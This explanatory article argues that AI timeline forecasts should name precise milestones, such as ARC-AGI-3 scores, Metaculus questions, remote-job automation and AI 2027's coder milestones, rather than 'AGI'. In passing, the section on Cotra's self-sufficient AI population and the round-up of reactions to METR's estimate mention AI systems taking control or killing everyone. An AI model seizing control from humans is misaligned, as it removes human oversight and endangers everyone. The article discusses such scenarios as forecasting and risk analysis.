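# Naming a precise milestone instead of "AGI" in AI timeline claims

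## Why "AGI" leaves a timeline claim unclear

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI of broadly human-level ability, but the term has no agreed definition. Forecasters still use it in timeline claims, which state when AI will reach some level of ability or effect, or how likely it is to do so by a given date. Some forecasters and researchers now prefer to name a milestone instead, meaning the specific event whose date they are forecasting. They argue that a listener can learn little from a sentence such as "AGI by 2030", and a dispute in September 2026 illustrates the problem.

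OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios, 2026). It is hard to tell what he meant. He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. According to Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026), he told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes another account of the briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Others disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, writes that "AGI has arrived", while Toby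 Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, is confident that Astra will fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

Brockman also advertised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, called the result meaningful progress in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, which the real world mostly lacks.

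Even the score depends on the test conditions. OpenAI reported 99.9% on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, and mentioned in a footnote that it had changed two settings. ARC Prize obtained 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with another. A harness is the software that shows the model each turn of the game and passes back its moves. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, which produced the lower score, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Under the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's system keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions, so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness, so the lower figure is the relevant one for its purposes. Forlini's article, which gives the Standard figure as 66%, needed a clarification the next day about the test conditions. A forecast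 of a score above 90% by Astra's launch day would have been right under the Provider Adapter harness but wrong under the Standard one.

A date for "AGI" is much easier to misunderstand than a percentage on a named test. A timeline claim contains an event, a date and usually a probability. Suppose a speaker thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will outperform people at most office work by 2030, and a 20% chance that it will learn new skills as efficiently as people do by then. If asked for the probability of AGI by 2030, the speaker could honestly answer either 80% or 20%, and a listener couldn't work out from either number what the speaker believes.

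### Definitions that come apart

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, collected several competing definitions of AGI in a 2026 essay. The table shows three of them, plus ARC Prize's definition.

| Definition of AGI | Whose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI, in its charter | Which work counts, and how to measure its value |
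| AI systems that are generally smarter than humans | OpenAI, elsewhere | Smarter than which humans, at what, with which tools |
| AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks | Google DeepMind | Which tasks are cognitive, and how many make "most" |
| A system that can learn any skill humans can, as efficiently as they do | ARC Prize | Efficient in attempts, in money or in energy |

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised some of the questions on the right in comments to Information Age about OpenAI's wording.

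A system could meet the charter definition and fail ARC Prize's. If a company trained it on every existing job, it might do most paid work better than people but still need far more practice than a person to learn a job outside its training. Another system could meet ARC Prize's definition and fail the charter's if, like a bright school leaver, it could learn almost any trade but could not yet practise one. Its release would not immediately change the labour market. The cognitive-tasks definition differs from the charter's on physical work, since an AI without hands might match people at most kinds of thinking and still fall short at much of what employers pay for.

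A one-word difference between definitions can also change whether a claim is true. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, requires AGI to have all the cognitive capabilities humans can exhibit, while the company's wording in the table uses "most". Walsh's example of the eight-year-old would refute a claim that AI has "all" of these capabilities, but not a claim that it has "most" of them.

Astra's results are also uneven. OpenAI reported scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which it lists under professional work. The two tests share no common scale, and OpenAI gave no human score for comparison, so the gap does not prove that Astra is worse than people at office work. But it does mean that nobody can infer from a system's success at learning games that it meets the charter definition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*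 noted that the launch left out one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work, which would have been closer to the charter's wording.

ARC Prize's definition is also unclear, because "efficiently" could refer to actions or money. At its highest effort setting, with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The corresponding run on the semi-private games cost about $17,000, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

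### Barring the word

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008) describes a remedy named after a party game in which a player must convey a word without saying it. People taboo a word when they stop using it during a discussion and say what they mean in other words. In Yudkowsky's example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. When they stop using the word "sound", they find that Albert meant acoustic vibrations and Barry meant an auditory experience, so they have no reason to disagree.

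Avoiding a term can also expose disagreement among people who think they agree. Yudkowsky's example was AI forecasting. If you asked a group of futurists whether we will have artificial intelligence in thirty years, he wrote, at least half would probably say yes and congratulate themselves on their consensus. If they had to describe what they expect to see without using the term, they might turn out to disagree considerably. Such hidden disagreement is probably the more common problem in timeline claims, because two people who both say "AGI by 2030" have no obvious reason to check whether they mean the same thing. Yudkowsky also warned against coining a replacement word. He wanted descriptions of observable things and internal mechanisms, so replacing "AGI" with "transformative AI" would not satisfy him unless a description came with it.

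In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers turned much the same idea into a procedure he called the method of elimination. He counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a term means. To test whether a dispute over a sentence S is verbal with respect to a term T, the parties stop using T. They then look for a sentence S′ in their remaining vocabulary that they really disagree about as part of the dispute over S. If they find one, the original dispute had some substance, and they can argue about S′ instead. If they find none, the dispute was verbal, except in the rare case where the language has no other words for the point at issue. If the dispute over S′ may itself be verbal, they repeat the test on its key terms. For disputes about what something is, Chalmers suggests giving the rival definitions subscripts, which here would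 be AGI₁ and AGI₂, and checking whether anyone disagrees about either.

Brockman and his critics are disagreeing about how to use the term "AGI" unless one of them rejects a specific claim about what Astra can do. ARC Prize and OpenAI agree on what Astra scored. Without changing position, Brockman can accept that Astra will fail at something a child finds easy, and Walsh that it fills in forms very quickly.

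Some of the disagreement may be factual, though. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reported a warning from independent researchers and benchmark creators that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimization. OpenAI denies in a footnote that its changed settings specifically target ARC-AGI-3. People can argue about how well Astra would do on new problems if it didn't have that kind of help, and they can do so without mentioning AGI.

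Chalmers allows that words sometimes matter in their own right, for instance in laws and contracts. "AGI" once did, because OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft contained a trigger that depended on the term, giving both companies a practical reason to care what counted as AGI. According to Siegler, Brockman told reporters that the term no longer had that contractual role, which removes one of the better reasons for arguing over its definition.

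The method of elimination suits people who are already arguing, but a forecaster has to get the wording right beforehand. Decision analysis, the formal study of choices under uncertainty, has a test for this. Ronald Howard's *Decision Analysis* (1988) calls it the clarity test, and it is also known as the clairvoyance test. A question is clear if a clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper and measuring instrument, but who has no judgment, could answer it without asking what it meant.

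A clairvoyant who knew everything about the year 2030 could not answer "Will AGI arrive by 2030?" without asking which definition the questioner had in mind. "Will an AI score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by 2030?" is much better, but the clairvoyant would still have to ask about the harness. The clairvoyant could answer once the question specified the harness, the set of games and whose measurement decides. Reworking a concept into conditions that an observer could check is called operationalizing it. The forecasting site Metaculus attaches such conditions to its questions.

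### The argument for naming the event

In premises, the case for the norm runs as follows.

1. People who say "AGI" mean different things by it.
2. AI will satisfy those meanings at different times, possibly years apart.
3. Listeners usually cannot tell which meaning a speaker intends.
4. So anyone who makes a timeline claim should name the event it is about.

The table shows that people use "AGI" to mean different things. Toner describes three people who think they are discussing the same thing, when one means OpenAI's model o3 with tools, another means an AI that could run civilization without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, consciousness included. She also points out that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

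In principle, a speaker could define "AGI" once and keep using it, but definitions and hedges tend to get dropped when a claim is repeated. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes Brockman leaving the matter to the reader, but only in the body of the article, not in the headline. Knowing about the problem does not seem to stop people from using the term either. In correspondence posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Milan complained that everyone now says AGI is badly specified and then talks about AGI timelines.

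The argument depends mostly on the premise about timing, because the ambiguity would hardly matter to a forecaster if AI met all the definitions within a few months of one another. Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, has claimed that most useful definitions of AGI amount to the same thing, and there is some reason to agree. An AI that could do nearly all paid work would need to learn quickly to cope with new jobs as they appeared, and an AI that learned as quickly as people do could soon take up nearly any job.

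Toner, who does not mention Newman, grants that this kind of view used to be reasonable. If AI had progressed smoothly, from mouse to chimpanzee to human, it would have met the various definitions of AGI at roughly the same time. But its capabilities have turned out to be "jagged", far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. She compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud, which is easy to point at from far away. In the early 2000s, the term was useful for distinguishing general systems from the narrow ones that filtered spam or read zip codes. Today's systems are inside the cloud, since they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

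Andrew Conner, Milan's correspondent, draws a parallel with the history of machines. Machines dig holes far better than people and wash dishes about as well, but people still do most of the work of making clothes, so there is no sensible date at which machines "outperformed humans in mechanical tasks".

The evidence from 2026 favors Toner's view, at least for the definitions now in use. Newman's claim holds up best for the strictest definitions, since an AI that surpassed people at everything would satisfy every ability-based definition in the table, regardless of the order in which it met them. But definitions built on "most" have already diverged, and many of the announcements rely on them.

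Toner's advice depends on what the speaker means. Someone who expects AI to change the world abruptly should name the milestone they expect to set off the change, such as the full automation of AI research, and explain why. Someone who only means that AI still has a long way to go can say that. Toner also cites a caution from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra that people interpret phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in very different ways, so a milestone worded like that would have the same problem as "AGI".

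Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, takes the more radical position that AGI cannot be defined at all. If AGI means the ability to solve every possible problem within a fixed time, he says, the "no free lunch" theorem rules it out, because no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. He then builds the most defensible definition he can. An AGI would do perhaps 90% of economically important tasks, leaving aside those that require direct manipulation of the physical world, with no more than a simple prompt or a single example. It would also compete with an average human professional on speed, cost and quality.

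He thinks this definition fails as well, because technology keeps changing which tasks are economically important. For example, the printing press replaced highly trained monks who copied manuscripts by hand. Taken literally, the definition implies that civilization has already reached AGI several times. Extending it to every task people will ever value makes it untestable, because we would have to wait decades to learn what those tasks are.

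Togelius considers fixing the list at the tasks that were valuable in January 2025. He concedes that this "sounds like a viable definition of something" but objects that such a famous concept should be less ephemeral. A dated list is still good enough for a timeline claim, even if nobody cares about the list in 2040, because a forecast has to come true or false only once. His argument is therefore much stronger against AGI as the name of a lasting kind of thing than against dated milestones. He recommends replacing "AGI" with a more precise term whenever it appears in an argument, which is close to the norm of naming a precise milestone. He expects this will often narrow the argument, and the philosopher Toby Ord, among others, has defended vague terms against that kind of narrowing.

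## The milestones proposed in its place

A good replacement for "AGI" would track something people care about, be possible to forecast and simple to state, and ideally depend only on what the AI can do. No proposed milestone meets all these criteria, partly because they conflict. For example, whether an AI *could* do accountants' work depends mostly on the AI, but nobody can be sure until firms try it. It is easier to check whether AI *has* replaced accountants, but that also depends on employers, regulators and prices.

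### Two Metaculus questions

People often cite two Metaculus questions as forecasts of AGI. The older one is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). For it to resolve, a single AI system has to:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which
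- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense by asking what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

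The system must also be unified enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe its progress in the game. This requirement stops a developer from passing by bundling four specialist programs together.

In August 2020 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett wrote a harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*. It also requires one unified system, which has to:

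- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions and do their best to unmask it
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from human-readable instructions, given suitable robotic hardware
- score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a large question-and-answer dataset that covers many fields of expertise
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each

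The table shows the median forecasts, meaning the date by which forecasters collectively gave each question a 50% chance of resolving.

| Time of forecast | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

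In October 2025, someone who looked up "the Metaculus date for AGI" could have found either 2027 or 2033. By early December 2026, Metaculus forecasters had again moved the median for Barnett's question earlier, to April 2030.

The two medians also moved in opposite directions between October 2025 and June 2026. Metaculus forecasters moved the weak question's median eight months later and Barnett's four months earlier. Anyone who used the weak question to gauge AI progress would have concluded that AGI was going to arrive later than previously expected.

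The likely cause is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. It was a sensible choice in 2020 because a player scores nothing until after a long series of correct moves, which made the game unusually hard for programs that learned by trial and error. The 100-hour limit also ruled out programs that needed vastly more practice than a person. The field then turned to language models, which can pass exams and hold conversations without playing Atari games. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an account of trying out OpenAI's computer-using agent, described the question as seemingly "resolved in spirit" but still open because of this one criterion. In February 2026, Blockchain News reported that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, thought AI had met three of the four criteria, with only the game left. The question was still open when Metaculus forecasters put its median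 at September 2027.

This makes the label "weakly general" misleading. Barnett's question doesn't include the game, so an AI could in principle count as "general" before any AI counted as "weakly general". The problem may also affect other forecasts, such as Metaculus's question about how many months will pass between weak AGI and superintelligence, which had a recent median of about 28. If that count starts when the weak question resolves, a delay over an Atari game would shorten the interval without bringing superintelligence any closer.

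The Ferrari requirement is a similar weak point in Barnett's question. An AI that could do all office work but couldn't control a robot's hands would have enormous effects without resolving the question. Both questions are concrete, but resolving them also requires somebody to build the system, run a proper Turing test and publish the result, so their dates depend partly on whether anyone chooses to do this.

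Barnett has promoted precise milestones mainly by writing forecasting questions. He later called his own criteria out of date and pointed to a newer question he considered clearer. It drops the model car and the benchmarks and keeps only a Turing test of at least two hours. The judges, and the humans the AI competes against, must all be experts on how AI systems fail. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human contestants. With five human contestants, for example, it would pass if half of the judges each rated it as more human than at least one of them. No unrelated criterion can delay this question's resolution, although imitating a person is still not the same as doing a person's job. The older question remains popular, with about 1,900 forecasters.

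### Transformative AI and economic growth

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, instead based a milestone on AI's effects. He defined transformative AI as AI that "precipitates" a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Almost by definition, this milestone tracks what many people care about, and an AI can reach it without resembling a human mind or being able to build a model car.

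The word "precipitates" is ambiguous. Suppose the AI of 2025 would take ten years to cause such a transition if AI progress stopped there, and the AI of 2026 would take only one. The 2026 system sets off the transition, but the 2025 system was already capable of doing so. If the 2025 system counts as transformative, so might much weaker AI that would slowly remake the economy over decades. Some forecasters think existing AI would do that, so for them the milestone would already have passed. If the 2025 system doesn't count, its status depends on whether a better system arrives before it can cause the transition.

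A forecaster could fix this by adding a deadline, such as "AI that would cause the transition within five years even if nothing better followed". But that version depends on what would happen if AI progress stopped, which even someone with access to future newspapers could not look up. The forecaster would also need to put a number on "comparable to the industrial revolution".

One proposed milestone is faster economic growth. In a 2025 debate between Barnett and Ege Erdil, who were both at the research group Epoch AI, the main threshold was growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) above 5% a year. Barnett's median estimate was 10 to 15 years away and Erdil's was 30 to 35. Much of their disagreement was about AI itself. Erdil saw gains in mathematics and coding but no comparable trend in planning and common sense, while Barnett thought that more training aimed at those weaknesses might fix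 them within years.

This is the easiest milestone here to check, because statisticians publish GDP figures. But US growth passed 5% in 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic. Erdil's suggestion of requiring several consecutive years helps exclude such rebounds, though the US had several such years in the mid-1960s without AI. GDP also depends on much more than AI. Barnett gave only a 70% to 80% chance that human-level systems would lead to 30% growth, a higher threshold that Epoch has discussed. Two people who agree on when those systems will arrive could therefore give different dates for the growth, because they disagree about regulation or how quickly companies change.

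### Every task and every occupation

The research group AI Impacts regularly surveys people who publish at the leading AI conferences and journals, and in October 2023 it asked them about two milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labor as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both milestones, respondents had to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt.

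The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation of labor a 50% chance by 2116. The 69-year gap is very odd, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every, or almost every, occupation. If anything, full automation of labor should come first, because some tasks aren't part of any occupation. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years.

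Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for full automation than for HLMI, but they point to several differences between the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, and think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a job that is hard to automate may well push people toward later dates, whereas "every task" is abstract enough that they can overlook such cases. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also think of an occupation as more than its tasks.

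Even with the same definition, the format of the question made a large difference. Some respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible within a set number of years. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Respondents apparently had no settled date in mind that a clear enough question could have brought out.

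Later papers can also misreport a careful definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That requirement would explain the later date, but the survey's instructions excluded it.

The dates are now old. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers the 2024 round of the survey, includes the phrase "sooner than we thought" in its title. The unexplained gap is the more lasting finding, since it shows that a small change in the milestone can shift a forecast substantially.

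HLMI is simple to state, and whether it has been reached depends mostly on the AI itself, though also on human wages. Its main weakness is the word "every". HLMI isn't reached until AI meets the standard on the last remaining task, and by then AI could have been running most research and much of the economy for years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* used a softer definition with its expert panel in June 2026. The AI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The median forecast was 2050, two decades after the Metaculus median for Barnett's question, even though this definition doesn't require a robot. The two forecasts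 also came from different forecasters, so the gap can't be attributed to wording alone. The Institute asked whether more than half of the panel would vote that such a system existed. A vote is easy to count, but it means forecasters must also predict the panel's future opinions.

### Remote jobs

Another possible milestone is AI being able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, which requires neither robotics nor the automation of every last task. The word "current" fixes the list of jobs, which addresses Togelius's worry that technology keeps changing which work matters. *AI Timelines* (Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2023) used this milestone to compare three forecasters who had each spent hundreds of hours on the subject. Their median estimates were 4 years for Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, 13 years for Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, and 40 years for Erdil.

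The dispute continued under a shared definition, so in Chalmers's terms it was not merely verbal. Cotra suspected that Kokotajlo generally preferred to focus on a weaker endpoint than she did, which would have made his timelines look shorter even where they agreed. That preference could explain much less of the gap between their timelines once both were answering the same question.

The remaining disagreement was mostly about how AI progress works. Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from models that estimate how much computing power it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI, and when developers will have it. Kokotajlo's estimate of the computing power needed was lower by a few factors of ten. He expected developers to train mostly on short tasks and only a little on long ones. Cotra was more worried about how poorly models learned from the information in front of them. Useful products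 had also kept arriving later than she expected.

Erdil objected to relying so heavily on the models. He gave a 50% chance that, in thirty years, he would think such a model had captured most of what mattered. Assuming it had, he more or less agreed with Cotra. If it had not, he saw no other clear path to AGI, and his dates were much later. His estimate of 40 years came from averaging over these two cases.

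Erdil had cut his estimate for the same milestone to about 30 years by the time of his debate with Barnett. He had underestimated progress in mathematics and the growth of AI companies' revenue. The question had stayed the same, so he had clearly changed his mind about AI rather than about the meaning of a word.

The remote-jobs milestone could still mean either 99% of remote workers or 99% of the distinct kinds of remote job, and these could be very different if a few occupations employ many of the workers. The clairvoyant may also have no evidence that AI is "able to replace" those workers until employers try it. Oliver Habryka, who hosted the discussion, called the question a far from perfect measure of AI risk. He thought most people's "timelines" were shorter than their answer to it, presumably because AI could become dangerous well before it could do nearly all remote work. Kokotajlo's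 later scenario, AI 2027, starts from a narrower and earlier milestone, the superhuman coder.

### A self-sufficient AI population

In early 2026 Cotra proposed a much later and more dramatic milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. She tries to avoid "AGI", which she thinks "practically begs to be watered down". Her milestone would be reached when AI systems and physical infrastructure could keep making more copies of the AIs indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to maintain their power plants and data centers, and eventually mine quartz, manufacture chips and build the robots that do all of this.

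She chose it because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves, so the milestone bears directly on human extinction. She adds that AIs might take control much earlier, while still depending on people for physical work, so nobody should wait for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

The milestone depends heavily on the world outside the AI. An AI might be capable of running a power grid through robots, but if humans still did the maintenance, the AI population would not be self-sufficient. Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, within a couple of years at most, and thinks the forecast should reveal whether someone disagrees with her about this, because the disagreement is important. Her argument is good if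 the purpose is to find out where people disagree, but weaker if the purpose is only to predict how capable AI will be, because a late date could reflect either weak AI or slow construction.

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* covers their reasons at length.

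Lee bases his case on how slowly things change in the physical world. Six years earlier, he had seen delivery robots working well on a university campus and written that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. Humanoid robots need better hands, and they must also be cheap, durable and easy to repair. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to the hundreds of millions of robots required. He also doubts that AIs would have all the unwritten knowledge that chip factories depend on. He suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

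Cotra thinks the robots' brains are a bigger obstacle than their bodies, and AI is improving the brains quickly. Companies would have a strong incentive to train AIs on the factory workers' knowledge before it was needed, and a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by experiment. She also allows that very advanced AI might bypass humanoid robots by designing tiny self-replicating machines. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he suspects it would take decades.

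Since nobody will test the milestone by removing all the humans, observers would have to judge indirectly whether it has been reached. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, and it's unclear whether the few humans still involved are replaceable.

She also calls self-sufficiency a pretty late milestone, and expects weaker versions to be more useful for policy. One is an AI population that needs only about a thousand unskilled people, who wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. Cotra and Lee agree that AI could run a society by directing human workers before robots could replace them, and Lee thinks this might be possible a decade or more earlier. But he thinks a thousand people would be far too few. He guesses it would take tens of millions, because people would have to be on site for tasks like dealing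 with a stuck robot at a mine in Chile or climbing a telephone pole.

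## AI 2027's superhuman coder and the other parts of a precise forecast

Kokotajlo's best-known forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about how AI might go from automating coding to superintelligence within about a year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought claims about the future were often too vague, so they tried to make theirs "as concrete and quantitative as possible". A separate forecast gives dates for the story's first milestone, the superhuman coder (SC).

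Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define an SC by what an AI company could do with it:

- Using 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human research engineers.
- On average, each copy would finish the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

A company with 200 research engineers would need to be able to run 6,000 copies of the AI, each doing in an hour what takes the company's best engineer 30 hours. Together they would do the coding work of 180,000 such engineers. The tasks can come from any researcher's specialty, but they involve only carrying out experiments, not deciding which ones to run.

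A clairvoyant would need little clarification of this definition to say when the milestone was met. Newspapers might not report it, though, because the forecast is about when the leading company develops a superhuman coder (SC) internally, and the company might not announce it.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained why the forecast starts with coding. When the host asked why the scenario has superhuman AI arriving in 2027, Lifland checked whether the host meant AI that beats the best humans at every task, because the answer depends on the milestone. He thinks AI could improve very quickly once it can do AI research by itself, so he forecasts when AI will automate coding, then when it will automate the rest of AI research, and then when it will become broadly superhuman. Coding also had a trend to extrapolate, in the time horizons that METR, a group that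 tests AI systems, measures on software tasks. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a set success rate, such as 50% or 80%.

Lifland's median for SC was 2030 and Nikola Jurkovic's was 2028, while three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. They all used the same definition, so their disagreement was about AI. They disagreed partly about how much progress separates an AI that does very well on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, from an SC. For example, an SC has to work from a vague description, without ready-made tests to show whether its code is right. The FutureSearch forecasters thought this progress would take about 18 months at the 2024 pace, while Lifland thought 6 and Jurkovic 3. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast* also argues for a later date, on the grounds that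 METR's tasks compare AI with competent people, whereas an SC has to beat the best engineer at a leading company.

### From coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since moved to a longer series of milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) says the group has basically abandoned the term "AGI", except as a vague name for the whole series. The table shows the main milestones. Each test assumes the AI arrives in the present day, so the standard doesn't rise as human workers come to rely on AI.

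| Milestone | In plain words | Test in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | With 5% of the company's computing power, the AI alone is as productive as the human coders would be without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Human researchers at the company are obsolete | The AI passes the AC test and, with 1% of the computing power, chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff who were all as skilled as the top researcher |
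| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of US remote jobs, though not all at once |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | The AI could do those jobs while being twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

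AC is easier to reach than SC because it only has to match the human coding staff, without SC's 30-fold advantages in speed and numbers. The AC milestone also compares AI working alone with humans working alone. A company with an AC might still get more done by keeping its engineers, so it could reach the milestone without laying anyone off.

Kokotajlo moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, whose median in December 2025 was mid-2032, moved his earlier by a similar amount. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. Lifland had also given a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow AC within three years.

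The forecasts changed again in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an SAR will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down substantially. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected an SAR soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself.

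In April, Kokotajlo forecast AC for mid-2028, and in November he forecast an SAR for 2027. Because an SAR must also pass the AC test, his forecast moved earlier by more than the two dates suggest.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a section called "Time Until What?" in its round-up of other forecasters' reactions to METR's estimate. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Although their dates are years apart, they don't necessarily disagree, because AI might be able to seize control before it is superintelligent.

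### Calculating a date for the Automated Coder

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) includes a model of AC simple enough to work out by hand. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1x means no speedup, so the model tracks the excess over 1 and assumes this excess doubles at regular intervals.

In August 2026 Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift needed for AC at 20x. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

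Months until AC = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21

Counting from August 2026, this gives a date of about May 2028.

All three inputs are uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. When Anthropic surveyed its own staff in April 2026, their answers averaged 4x. Earlier answers had averaged 1.25x, and a rise to 4x in seven months would mean a doubling time of only two months. Correcting for an unusually capable new model brings this to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly because researchers he respects thought growth was slower. The group's full model puts the uplift needed for AC at 32x, but he lowered the figure because companies can also use AI for coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people.

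The next table shows what happens to his forecast when one input changes and the other two stay the same.

| Changed input | Months until AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| Current uplift is 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift is 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |

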